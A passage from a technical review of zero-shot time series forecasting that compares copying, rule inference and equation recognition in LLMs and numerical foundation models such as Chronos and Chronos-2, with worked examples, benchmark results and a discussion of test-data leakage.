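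Some evidence supports the idea that training on text produces generally useful layers. This would explain why the frozen GPT-2 did better than a linear model on traffic and exchange rates, and why pretrained weights gave Qiu and colleagues a modest advantage even over trainable random ones. But Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage after 100 million samples, and Tan and colleagues found none with CALF. None of the three studies included a control network pretrained on sequences that have structure but no connection with the world, such as computer-generated strings with a made-up grammar. If such a network worked as well as GPT-2, the benefit could not come from the content of the text.

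The results therefore mostly support Dai and colleagues on generative knowledge. Layers trained on text can pass on some useful structure, but layers trained on time series pass on more, and on small datasets a single layer or none does as well. These experiments did not test contextual knowledge, because their prompts never contained any news about the future. A backbone that received the heatwave announcement would have information unavailable to any replacement without a text input.

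## Series from known equations: rule learning or copying

The backbone experiments used series such as traffic and exchange rates, whose true rules are unknown. When a series is computed from an equation, forecasts can be compared with a known rule, but a good forecast alone does not show whether the model has generative knowledge. The model might have inferred the rule from the history, copied what followed a similar earlier stretch, or recognised the equation from its training text.

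### Three ways to continue a series

The logistic map, a simple model of population growth, computes each value from the one before it:

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

At $r = 3.9$ the values are chaotic. They never settle into a repeating cycle, and small differences between two runs grow quickly. The first 17 values, starting from 0.2, are 0.200, 0.624, 0.915, 0.303, 0.824, 0.566, 0.958, 0.156, 0.514, 0.974, 0.098, 0.345, 0.881, 0.409, 0.943, 0.210 and 0.647.

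Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, give a short algorithm for copying:

1. Take the last $D$ values of the history.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance between them and every earlier run of $D$ values, leaving out the most recent runs.
3. Find the closest run and copy the values that followed it.
4. If the copy reaches the end of the history, repeat the copied stretch.

With $D = 2$, the algorithm looks for the pair most like (0.210, 0.647). The best match is the first pair, (0.200, 0.624), at a distance of 0.025, so the forecast is the values that followed that pair: 0.915, 0.303 and so on.

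A forecaster could instead guess that each value is a quadratic function of the one before. The first four values then give three equations for the three unknown coefficients. Solving them gives $x_{t+1} \approx 3.901x_t - 3.901x_t^2$, which is almost exactly the true rule.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.891 | 0.379 | 0.918 | 0.293 | 0.807 |
| Copied from the history | 0.915 | 0.303 | 0.824 | 0.566 | 0.958 |
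| Quadratic fitted to four values | 0.891 | 0.379 | 0.918 | 0.292 | 0.806 |

A forecaster that recognised the logistic map would need only the first two values, because $0.624 / (0.2 \times 0.8) = 3.9$. Its forecasts would also be within 0.001 of the truth. Recognition and inference therefore look the same on a famous equation, and with a long enough history copying can look good too. The three come apart when the experimenter varies the equation and the history:

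| Test | Copying | Inference | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous equation, long history | works | works | works |
| Famous equation, a few values | fails | works | works |
| New equation, long history | works | works | fails |
| New equation, a few values or an unvisited range | fails | works | fails |

### Reading a rule from digit probabilities

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, compared LLaMA-13b's predictions for several kinds of series with the rules that generated each series. They gave the model about 1,000 values of each series in LLMTime's format, without describing the series. They rescaled every series to run from 1.50 to 8.50 so that each value had three digits.

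Liu and colleagues computed the LLM's whole distribution for the next value from its digit probabilities, as LLMTime does for scoring, instead of sampling forecasts. Each further digit splits a bin of the histogram into ten. A complete three-digit histogram requires a query for each of the 100 possible pairs of leading digits at every time step. They avoided most of this work by reusing the computation for the shared history and splitting only the bins near the peak.

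For random systems, they measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the true distribution $p$ and the LLM's distribution $\tilde{p}$:

$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(x)\,\tilde{p}(x)}\,dx$$

Identical distributions have a distance of 0. If two outcomes each have a true probability of 50%, a forecast of 90% and 10% has a distance of 0.11. For systems without randomness, the measure was the squared difference between the LLM's mean forecast and the true value.

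Their systems included the logistic map with and without noise, one coordinate of the Lorenz system (a chaotic model of atmospheric convection), and Markov chains, which jump between a few states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For most systems, the LLM's error fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the history reduced the error by about the same proportion.

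Liu and colleagues drew the Markov chains' jump probabilities at random, which rules out recognition. A forecaster could still copy in a pooled way, by counting what followed every earlier visit to the current state. The chains cannot distinguish this from inferring the rule, because counting is how one infers a random table of probabilities. With four states and 1,000 steps, each state has about 250 visits, enough to estimate a probability of 0.25 to within about 0.03.

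On the noisy logistic map, LLaMA-13b also learned that the next value is more uncertain after some values than after others. Pooling many matches can produce this, but copying a single match cannot, because it gives one number and no spread. With long histories, the LLM did better than a small neural network that Liu and colleagues trained to predict each value from the one before, even though they had built the correct bell-shaped distribution into the network.

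Two other results suggest that the LLM had not fully inferred the rule. On the noiseless logistic map, its forecasts improved gradually as the history grew, whereas a forecaster that had found the quadratic would reach the limit set by rounding after a handful of values. In Brownian motion, each value is the previous one plus a random step. The steps have the same distribution everywhere, so a forecaster that knew this could estimate their typical size to within 7% after 100 steps and 2% after 1,000, but LLaMA-13b stopped improving after about 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Brownian motion wandering away from the values it has already visited, while their other systems keep returning to the same range. A forecaster that relies on earlier visits to similar values would have this problem.

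(They argue that memorisation is very unlikely because a thousand three-digit numbers can form $10^{3000}$ sequences, far more than any training text could contain. This rules out a memorised sequence but not a memorised equation, and both the logistic map and the Lorenz system are textbook examples.)

### When rounding matters

In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta_0$ grows on average as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\,e^{t/\tau}$$

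where $\tau$ is the Lyapunov time, the time in which an error grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$. For the logistic map at $r = 3.9$ it is about two steps. The formula holds only while the error is small, since no error can exceed the range of the series.

Rounding to three digits gives a typical error of about 0.03% of the range. Even a forecaster with the exact equation would then lose track of the series after

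$$t = \tau \ln\frac{1}{0.0003} \approx 8.1\,\tau$$

Each further digit adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ Lyapunov times to the limit. If the forecaster also rounds every value it writes and computes the next from that value alone, it adds a new error at each step. At 30 values per Lyapunov time, these errors shorten the limit from about 8.1 to 6.7 Lyapunov times.

Dai and colleagues are right that converting a chaotic series to digits loses important information, but forecasts usually fail for other reasons, much sooner than rounding alone would make them fail. If an error reaches 10% of the range after two Lyapunov times, it has grown as though it started at 1.4% of the range, about 45 times the rounding error.

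### Copying against foundation models

In the earlier *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos on 135 chaotic systems with 20 starting points each. The model received 512 values, or 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 300. They counted a forecast as valid until its percentage error (on a scale from 0 to 200) passed 30.

Chronos's forecasts remained valid for up to about one Lyapunov time. Its three largest versions did better than every model that Zhang and Gilpin trained on the same 512 values, except NBEATS. Chronos's training data included no dynamical systems, so recognition is an unlikely explanation. Copying is a better explanation, because Chronos did best when the last 30 values closely resembled an earlier stretch and did worse when the system drifted over time.

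The 2025 study then ran the copying algorithm itself for comparison. The second column gives the valid time in Lyapunov times, and the third gives the mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time, on series with a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Valid time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.15 | 0.233 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 |

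(Chronos's valid time is longer here than in the 2024 study, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute times.)

Copying used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos. It also had the lowest error on recordings of heartbeats and electronic circuits, though Moirai and Time-MoE did slightly better on simulated turbulence. With short histories, which are less likely to contain a good match, Chronos did better than copying.

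TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often failed by flattening their forecasts towards the average rather than by copying. Even Chronos can do more than copy, as an example in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows. The series is a wave that grows and then shrinks. Chronos matched the last part of the shrinking wave to the small waves at the beginning and wrongly forecast renewed growth. When the growing part was left out of the history, Chronos had no growth to copy and partly continued the decline.

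Zhang and Gilpin also derive how copying should improve with more history. A chaotic system keeps returning to a set of states called its attractor, which usually has a fractional dimension $d$. Among $L$ points scattered over the attractor, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as $L^{-1/d}$, and the error of the copied forecast shrinks with it. For the Lorenz system, where $d$ is about 2, halving the error takes about four times as much history. Across systems, the measured rate of improvement had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted rate. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that the same geometry partly explains the power laws in LLaMA's errors. Comparing LLaMA's rate of improvement with $1/d$ for each system would test this directly.

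A 2026 reply, *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, objects that copying cannot reproduce chaos, because a copied forecast eventually repeats itself and a chaotic series never does. Zhang and Gilpin accept that the output is periodic, but argue that a long enough copied stretch has nearly the right statistics. In their own tests on forecasts of more than 300 Lyapunov times, copying captured the differences between systems in fractal dimension better than DynaMix, a model trained on chaotic systems (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.52), but it was worse on how fast errors grow (0.34 against 0.47).

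### Do language models copy too?

LLMs have circuits that could do this kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever token came after it. If "the cat sat on the mat" appears earlier in a text, a later "the cat" makes "sat" more likely. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several such heads together could match longer runs of numbers, which would explain how a model trained on text can forecast at all.

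*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Liu's group, provides more direct evidence. It measured how strongly a small change to each input token would affect the confidence of LLaMA-3.2's forecast. On the Lorenz system and the logistic map, the most influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the end of the history. On Brownian motion, recent values generally mattered most, but an old drop that happened to resemble the latest one also mattered. These are individual examples from small models, and a forecaster that fitted a curve through similar past cases would depend on the same tokens.

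Copying might also explain why tiny noise disrupted GPT-4's forecasts in the tests by Park and colleagues. A model that copies by matching strings of digits would be much more sensitive to noise than the copying algorithm, which compares values, because a change in the last digit breaks an exact match. Noise of 1% of a series' standard deviation only reduced the algorithm's valid time from about 2.2 to 2.1 Lyapunov times.

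### Forecasts with nothing to copy

The strongest evidence that LLMs do more than copy comes from series that never return to an earlier state. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) used the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixed alloy separates into two phases. They wrote the alloy's state at each moment as three-digit numbers for 14 points along a line, then asked LLMs for the next state. The alloy keeps separating, so no earlier state should closely match the current one as a whole, although individual points may resemble others.

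With ten or more moments of history, Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as standard first-order numerical methods, which use the equation. Its error fell in inverse proportion to the number of moments. That trend is weak evidence by itself, because Bao and colleagues packed more moments into the same period, so repeating the last state would also become more accurate at that rate. The level of accuracy matters more, because they chose cases in which the material changed substantially between moments, and they report that simple continuation methods could not account for the LLMs' ten-step forecasts. On a related equation for heat in an insulated bar, the forecasts also kept the total heat roughly constant.

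But the LLMs' error rose when the line had more points. A finer grid does not normally make a stable numerical method less accurate, so the LLMs were probably using an approximation rather than the equation itself, one that gets harder to apply as the output gets longer.

Such an approximation can be quite general. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained tiny transformers on one chaotic system and tested them on another. The networks used several past values to infer the system's hidden state, then estimated how often each region of states leads to each other region. They used more past values for more complex systems, although the single input series did not reveal the complexity directly. This method combines evidence from the whole history instead of copying the best match. However, it still only estimates what usually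 happens next, so it does not help in regions the history has never visited. The networks were also trained on numbers, so the results show what the architecture can do but not what it learns from text.

A system that suddenly collapses would be a good test of forecasting in a region the series has not visited. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tried this with a model of a food chain. Chronos-2 and PANDA, a model trained on chaotic systems, both failed at long-term forecasts, although PANDA was accurate for several cycles. Both also failed in the long term when the food chain survived, so the collapse cannot be the only reason.

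### Recognising an equation

Most evidence on whether LLMs recognize known equations comes from tests that ask for the equation instead of the next values. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 well-known physics equations to recover from data. Its error dropped suddenly instead of gradually, which suggests that it had memorized the equations. The benchmark therefore rewrites familiar equations in unusual forms and adds new synthetic ones.

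*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also changes published formulas, for example by adding a term to a law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. It found that current LLMs can discover some laws but not reliably. One reason is that LLM agents often proposed a good law but didn't select it from their own candidates.

Language models' factual knowledge about chaotic systems is also uneven. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (2026) tested 14 models on logical questions about such systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest among the models that answered all 40,886 questions, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was only 0.05 on questions about when a system changes from one kind of behaviour to another, such as the value of $r$ at which the logistic map becomes chaotic.

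Forecasting tests of the newest LLMs on these series are scarce. As recently as August 2026, *Predicting the Unpredictable* described how well LLM-based methods work on chaotic systems as underexplored. The LLaMA experiments above used small models that had no chance to reason or run code before producing the next number. A current LLM could write out the three equations for the quadratic, solve them and calculate the forecast. Testing it on a few values from a newly invented map, with and without reasoning, would show whether it can infer a rule and whether it needs an explicit calculation to do so.

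## Chronos and the numerical foundation models

Chronos has the architecture of a language model, which is designed to predict the next item in a sequence, but it was trained only on numbers. This separates the architecture from the knowledge that an LLM acquires from text. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) asked whether a good language model should "just work" on time series. They used four sizes of T5, a family of networks built for text, ranging from 20 million to 710 million parameters, and changed little except the vocabulary.

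### Values as a vocabulary

Chronos uses a fixed list of tokens, so it quantises the measurements. It first divides every value by $s$, the mean absolute value of the history. The eight demand readings in the scoring example average 29 gigawatts, so the second afternoon's reading of 40 gigawatts becomes 40/29 = 1.379. Chronos subtracts nothing, so zeros stay zero, which matters for data such as solar output at night or sales of a product that nobody bought.

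It then rounds the result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced values from −15 to 15. The centre of bin $j$ is

$$c_j = -15 + (j-1)\,\frac{30}{4093}$$

The closest centre to 1.379 is number 2,236, at 1.3816, so the input for that afternoon is token 2,236. Converting back gives 1.3816 × 29 = 40.07 gigawatts, an error of 0.07. Neighbouring centres are 0.21 gigawatts apart in this example, so the rounding error stays below 0.11 gigawatts. Two more tokens, one for missing values and one for the end of a series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. The input includes no dates, so the model can detect a daily or yearly cycle only from the values.

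During training, T5 learns to give the next token a high probability. The training data contained about 84 billion observations from 28 datasets. Ansari and colleagues added variety by taking weighted averages of up to three series from different datasets and by generating a million artificial series. Like LLMTime, Chronos forecasts by sampling 20 paths one token at a time. It then converts the tokens back into gigawatts.

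The training loss penalizes a prediction in a neighbouring bin as much as one in a distant bin, a weakness that digit strings share. The model still learned the order of its tokens from the data, and it put its probability on runs of neighbouring bins, sometimes with two peaks.

The choice of scale causes worse problems than the number of bins. The demand readings above use only tokens 2,142 to 2,236, or 95 of the 4,094. A wave that moves between 49 and 51 would have seven levels. If a shop sells one unit of a product every 20 days, the mean is 0.05 and the highest value Chronos can output is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, so it cannot forecast the sale of one unit. Dai and colleagues are right that tokens can lose information in this way, but subtracting the mean first would fix the problem with the wave. A larger vocabulary slightly improved the MASE, but beyond a certain size it made the probabilistic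 forecasts worse.

### The same network with and without text

Ansari and colleagues also trained versions of Chronos that started from T5 weights pretrained on web text. For the two larger sizes, the training loss fell faster at first with these weights than with random ones, but ended higher. On the benchmarks, each text-pretrained model scored within the range of three randomly initialised models of the same size, or slightly worse.

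T5's knowledge of numbers has little chance to help in this comparison. Cutting the text vocabulary to 4,096 entries gives token 2,236 the starting vector of an unrelated word piece, with nothing to link it to the number 40. The experiment therefore tests whether the layers between input and output learned something from text that is useful for other sequences. Apparently they had learned nothing that still helped after this much numerical training. Zhang and colleagues found the same with GPT-2 after 100 million samples.

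On 27 datasets outside its training data, Chronos outperformed LLMTime and GPT4TS and roughly matched the best specialised networks, although GPT4TS and the specialised networks had trained on each dataset. Chronos, LLMTime and GPT4TS all use language-model architectures, but only Chronos learned from a large collection of numerical series. This supports Dai and colleagues' claim that knowledge from text is a poor basis for generating a signal. It also counts against their main argument, because Chronos is a universal model of the kind they reject.

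### What Chronos-2 changed

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) abandoned the value bins, so the model no longer rounds scaled values to a fixed set. It subtracts the mean of the history, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that compresses extreme values. The demand readings have a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 6.4, so a reading of 40 becomes 1.72 after the division and 1.31 after the inverse hyperbolic sine. A reading ten standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0.

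Chronos-2 groups 16 consecutive values into a patch and converts each patch, along with its position in time and a marker for missing values, into a vector. Two weeks of hourly demand take 21 patches, compared with 336 tokens in the original Chronos. The model then alternates between time attention layers, which connect the patches of one series, and group attention layers, which connect related series at the same patch position. If the operator puts demand and temperature in one group, the input can include next week's temperature forecast, while the model treats next week's demand as missing and fills it in. The model uses the past values in the group to relate the two series, so it needs no further training.

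The output is a set of 21 quantiles for each future step, from 1% to 99%. For a quantile level $q$, a forecast $\hat{z}$ and an outcome $z$, the training loss is

$$q\,\max(z-\hat{z},\,0) + (1-q)\,\max(\hat{z}-z,\,0)$$

If demand reaches 46, a 90% quantile forecast of 44 has a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, ignoring the normalisation, and a forecast of 48 has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Because forecasting too low is penalised nine times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount, the best forecast is the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying under. The loss also grows with the size of the error.

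*Chronos-2* by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) acknowledges that the model outputs separate quantiles for each step and cannot generate coherent paths, which the original Chronos could generate.

The 2026 paper also tests several patch lengths. On GIFT-Eval, the loss relative to the seasonal naive forecast was 0.499 with patches of 16, 0.518 with patches of 64, and 0.572 with patches of 8. Longer patches can therefore lose useful detail, but shortening them does not always improve the forecast.

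### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Chen and Wang compiled GIFT-Eval results as they stood on 14 July 2026. Each figure is a geometric mean over the 97 tasks of the weighted quantile loss, relative to the seasonal naive forecast. This loss combines the losses for several quantiles and approximates CRPS.

| Forecaster | Relative quantile loss |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.912 |
| DLinear | 0.846 |
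| N-BEATS | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 |

The three TSFMs at the bottom worked zero-shot and were far ahead of the others. Their advantage is smaller for point forecasts, so part of the gap probably reflects the seasonal naive method's poor estimates of uncertainty. In the 2025 results of Ansari and colleagues, Chronos-2 had a relative MASE of 0.70 on GIFT-Eval. AutoARIMA had 1.07, so on average it was worse than repeating the last season.

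Larger numerical foundation models forecast somewhat better, though they are still tiny compared with current LLMs. The original Chronos improved steadily from 20 million to 710 million parameters, and Yao and colleagues found the same trend over a wider range. But a version of Chronos-2 with 28 million parameters came within about one percentage point of the 120-million version on GIFT-Eval and ran nearly twice as fast.

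Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, the other main benchmark, 32 involve a single series, 26 involve forecasting several series together and 42 include covariates. Several of the people who built Chronos-2 also built fev-bench. In the 2026 paper, Chronos-2 had a relative MASE of 0.645, compared with about 0.70 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.76 for CatBoost, a decision-tree method that Ansari and colleagues tuned and retrained for each task. Without group attention, Chronos-2's average improvement over the baseline fell by 4.1 percentage points, most of its 5.2-point lead over the next-best TSFM. Much of group attention's benefit came from the covariates, and it helped only modestly on tasks with several series but no covariates.

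Covariates can make a forecast much more accurate, as they did when Chronos-2 predicted the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany. From past prices alone, its forecast was reasonable but imprecise. It improved greatly when the input included the published day-ahead forecasts of load and of wind and solar generation. Ansari and colleagues chose this example because it had the largest gain of all their energy tasks, so the typical benefit is smaller.

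Dai and colleagues objected that a run of zeros can mean a closed shop in one series and a loose sensor in another. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a shop that closes for a long period. From sales alone, Chronos-2 produced a very uncertain forecast. When given a column that recorded whether the shop was open, it forecast zeros with confidence and then a recovery on the reopening date. The column supplied information missing from the sales figures, and the model did not need to be specific to retail to use it.

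### Learning from artificial series

The strongest evidence against the claim that domains share no structure comes from models trained entirely on artificial data. Ansari and colleagues generate artificial series by combining random trends, cycles and irregular movements, and by simulating random autoregressive and exponential-smoothing processes. All of Chronos-2's training on related series uses artificial data, which they make by mixing several of these series together, either at the same time step or with a delay.

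They trained three versions for the same number of steps. The table gives their relative quantile losses:

| Training data | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Real and artificial | 0.499 | 0.531 |
| Artificial only | 0.509 | 0.551 |
| Real only | 0.516 | 0.581 |

The comparison on fev-bench is unfair to the version trained on real data, because its training included no groups of related series. GIFT-Eval is a fairer test because it consists mainly of single series. On GIFT-Eval, the version trained on artificial data did slightly better than the one trained on real data, and its loss was about half that of the seasonal naive forecast.

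That model was trained on random mixtures of trends, cycles and autoregressions, not on sales, traffic or electricity data. The mixtures would have been poor preparation for forecasting these domains if the domains had nothing in common. Forecasters evidently do not need a symmetry that holds in every domain.

What the domains share could still be as simple as persistence and repetition, which would fit Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that universal models do little more than smooth the past. River data from 1,582 German catchments provide a test. Ansari and colleagues measured the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the flow. These are the median scores:

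| Forecaster | Median efficiency |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, past flow only | 0.15 |
| Chronos-2 with weather | 0.68 |
| Neural networks trained on the catchments | 0.90 |

Smoothing the past cannot explain the rise from 0.15 to 0.68. Chronos-2 had no river flows in its training data, so it must have inferred from each river's history how the flow responds to rain. But an efficiency of 0.68 leaves an error of 32% of the variance, compared with 10% for the specialised networks. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on the river data closed this gap. General structure therefore goes a long way, and training on the domain adds something substantial. (All the models received the weather that actually occurred, so this was a simulation. A real forecast would also suffer from errors in the weather forecast.)

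### Trends, waves and leading indicators

High benchmark averages can hide failures on very simple series. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimpleTimeBench, a set of tests built from 28 kinds of artificial series, such as straight lines, exponential curves, sine waves and random walks. It tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto zero-shot. Chronos-2 did best overall and forecast many of the series well, but all three models shared some faults.

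Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai produced forecasts that were biased towards the historical mean. On a measure where 0.5 means no bias, they scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.80 respectively on trends and periodic signals. Their forecasts also moved too little. The ratio of the true series' movement to the forecast's should be 1, but it was between 1.88 and 2.20. The models had particular difficulty with exponential growth.

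The original Chronos had similar trouble. When it was given the first 120 months of a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, its median forecast levelled off, although the actual numbers kept rising. When it was given all 144 months, its forecast followed the trend more closely. It forecast straight-line trends well but struggled with exponential ones, which Ansari and colleagues thought might be rare in the training data.

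A flat forecast is sometimes correct. For a random walk, the best point forecast is the last value, repeated. But a forecast can also be flat because the model is uncertain about a regular pattern. If a model gives equal weight to a sine wave that continues on time and one that is half a cycle late, their average is a straight line. A well-calibrated model should be this uncertain only when the history is short or noisy, and the waves in SimpleTimeBench are neither complex nor hard to identify.

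Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential curves alone reduced its percentage error on them by more than half, so normalising the input did not make the fault unavoidable. Fine-tuning on all 28 kinds of series together improved percentage error by a median of only under 5%. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but acknowledge that longer or different training might have solved the problem.

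Most surprisingly, Chronos-2 failed to make good use of leading indicators. In these tests, the covariate was an exact copy of the target series that ran ahead of it, so the input already contained the values to be forecast. Without the covariate, Chronos-2's error on a random walk was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. Adding the covariate reduced this ratio only to 0.98, when it should have been close to zero.

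A river provides a more realistic case. Water takes roughly 14 hours to travel between two gauges on the Delaware River, so the upstream gauge gives early notice of the level downstream. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they trained on the series. They also constructed a test in which the covariate contained NVIDIA's future share price. The table gives the MASE without and with the leading indicator:

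| | River, without | River, with | NVIDIA, without | NVIDIA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

In the river test, the two models performed almost equally because Chronos-2 was much better without the indicator. The NVIDIA test shows the weakness clearly, since a forecaster given tomorrow's share price should be able to use it, even though nobody has that price in practice.

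These results seem to conflict with Chronos-2's large gains from covariates on fev-bench. The timing of the covariates may explain the difference. A promotion raises sales on the same day, and group attention connects series at the same position in time. To use an indicator that leads the target by 14 hours, the network must also carry the indicator's latest values forward in time before passing them to the target. The architecture allows this, and fine-tuning on leading indicators reduced the error by 17% to 24%, depending on the measure. Removing the artificial series with same-time relationships from the training data also hurt fev-bench scores more than removing those with delays, so same-time relationships probably matter more on that benchmark.

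If this explanation is right, the operator of a river model can easily fix the problem by shifting the upstream readings 14 hours later and entering them as a covariate with known future values. The relationship then holds within each hour, and Chronos-2 uses that kind of relationship well.

### A road, a power grid and the stock market

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six TSFMs on two recently collected datasets and one older one. The new datasets were about two hours of second-by-second vehicle counts at a road junction in Romania and 17 months of hourly readings from the Polish power grid. The older dataset was the daily prices since 1993 of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The errors below are symmetric percentages, which divide each error by the average of the forecast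 and the outcome.

| Data and horizon | Simple method | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Road, 10 seconds | ARIMA, 22% | 17% |
| Road, 30 minutes | Running average, over 35% | 28% |
| Grid, 12 hours | Running average, 13% | about 3.9% |
| Grid, 4 weeks | ARIMA, 19% | 6.4% |
| Share index, 1 day | Random walk, 0.79% | 0.82% |
| Share index, 1 year | ARIMA, 9.7% | 8.6% |

The simple methods that Chronos-2 beat by a very wide margin on the grid data were badly suited to the task. They were a fixed ARIMA model, a running average and a random walk with drift, and apparently none of them repeated the previous day or week. The seasonal naive forecast would have been a much better baseline. The result does show that Chronos-2 finds daily and weekly cycles in a series that is not on the published list of its training data.

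The long-horizon results also rest on little data. With 900 seconds of history, the method of Michael and colleagues allows only two separate 30-minute tests in the road data. The one-year forecasts of the share index use about 31 tests, and those prices were public long before anyone trained the models. At one day ahead, where there is far more data, no TSFM beat the random walk by a useful margin. Chen and Wang warn against generalising from one financial task to finance as a whole. They recommend comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining on the asset and horizon of interest.

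The test also measured how often outcomes fell outside the models' 80% intervals, which should happen 20% of the time. On the 30-minute road forecasts, about 93% of outcomes fell outside TimesFM's intervals and about 76% fell outside Moirai-2.0's. Chronos-2 and TiRex, a TSFM built on a recurrent network, stayed within 6 percentage points of 20% at every horizon. A grid operator who used such narrow intervals as those of TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 to set spare capacity would run short far too often, even if the median forecasts were good.

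Michael and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture and conclude that patch-based models become overconfident at long horizons. But they describe Chronos-2 as quantising values into tokens, which only the original Chronos does. Chronos-2 also uses patches, so patches cannot be the cause. A more plausible explanation is that TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 build a long forecast from a chain of shorter ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, whereas Chronos-2 forecasts up to 1,024 steps at once.

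### What a zero-shot score can hide

Leakage is harder to rule out for a TSFM than for a model trained on one dataset, because the training collections are large. For each model, fev-bench lists the percentage of tasks affected by leakage and replaces the scores on those tasks with imputed ones. In Ansari and colleagues' October 2025 results, leakage affected 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 8% for both TimesFM-2.5 and Toto-1.0, 1% for TiRex and none for Chronos-2.

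Such lists depend on accurate records of the training data. For the GIFT-Eval results above, Chen and Wang found that the submissions for Moirai-2.0, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 were all declared free of test data leakage. These declarations did not come from an independent audit. Chen and Wang note that the best protection is to test a model on outcomes that became available only after its training ended.

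A model can also have been trained on the earlier part of a test series but not on the outcomes. Chronos-2's training data overlapped with the training portions of some GIFT-Eval datasets, but not the test portions. Chen and Wang do not count this as leakage, but it makes the series less new to the model than "zero-shot" implies.

The version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial data limits how much any of this can matter. It cannot have memorised a real outcome, and its relative loss on GIFT-Eval was 0.509, compared with 0.499 for the version that also learned from real data. Leakage and familiarity together therefore explain very little of the advantage over Auto-ARIMA's 0.912. (The developers could still have adjusted their artificial data after looking at benchmark scores, which would be a slower and weaker form of leakage.)

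Information about a test series can also leak into training through other series from the same period. If a model is trained on Paris sales from March 2020 and tested on Lyon sales from the same month, it has already seen the effect of the same lockdown, though not the Lyon figures. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that a fully rigorous test would use only series that begin after the last training observation. They consider the risk small for Chronos, which receives no dates and so could recognise March 2020 only by the shape of the series.

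Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that "zero-shot" forecasters can draw on different kinds of evidence. LLMTime relies on what an LLM learned from text, Chronos on what it learned from other series, and a third kind of system looks up similar series in an external store while it forecasts. That store might contain a series closely related to the test series, including its later values. Kong and colleagues want benchmarks to rank these systems separately and to publish the contents of any such store. They propose a list of disclosures but do not measure how much leakage affects existing scores.

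### When a simple local model is enough

A local model learns only from the series it forecasts, so its main handicap is the cost of estimating parameters from limited data. If a series follows an autoregression with $p$ coefficients, fitting them to $n$ observations multiplies the squared error of a one-step forecast by roughly

$$1 + \frac{p}{n}$$

Estimating four coefficients from 36 quarterly observations raises the error by about 11%, while estimating them from 5,000 hourly observations raises it by only 0.08%. A TSFM avoids this added error, but its forecast for that series won't be ideal either. If its error is always 2% above the ideal, it is more accurate than the fitted autoregression only when there are fewer than 200 observations.

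Tests of the original Chronos are consistent with this. On series generated by autoregressions with one or two coefficients, a fitted autoregression had a lower squared error than Chronos. With three or four coefficients, Chronos matched a fitted model with the correct number of coefficients and beat AutoARIMA, which had to select the number from the data.

Real series seldom follow such a simple equation, and more data does not help a model whose equation is wrong, so TSFMs can also forecast more accurately on long records. For example, hourly demand combines daily, weekly and yearly cycles with irregular disturbances, which a TSFM can represent more easily than a standard ARIMA model. The case for a TSFM is strongest when the series has clear structure, when informative covariates have known future values, or when there are many related series and no time to build a model for each. Chronos-2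 forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor.

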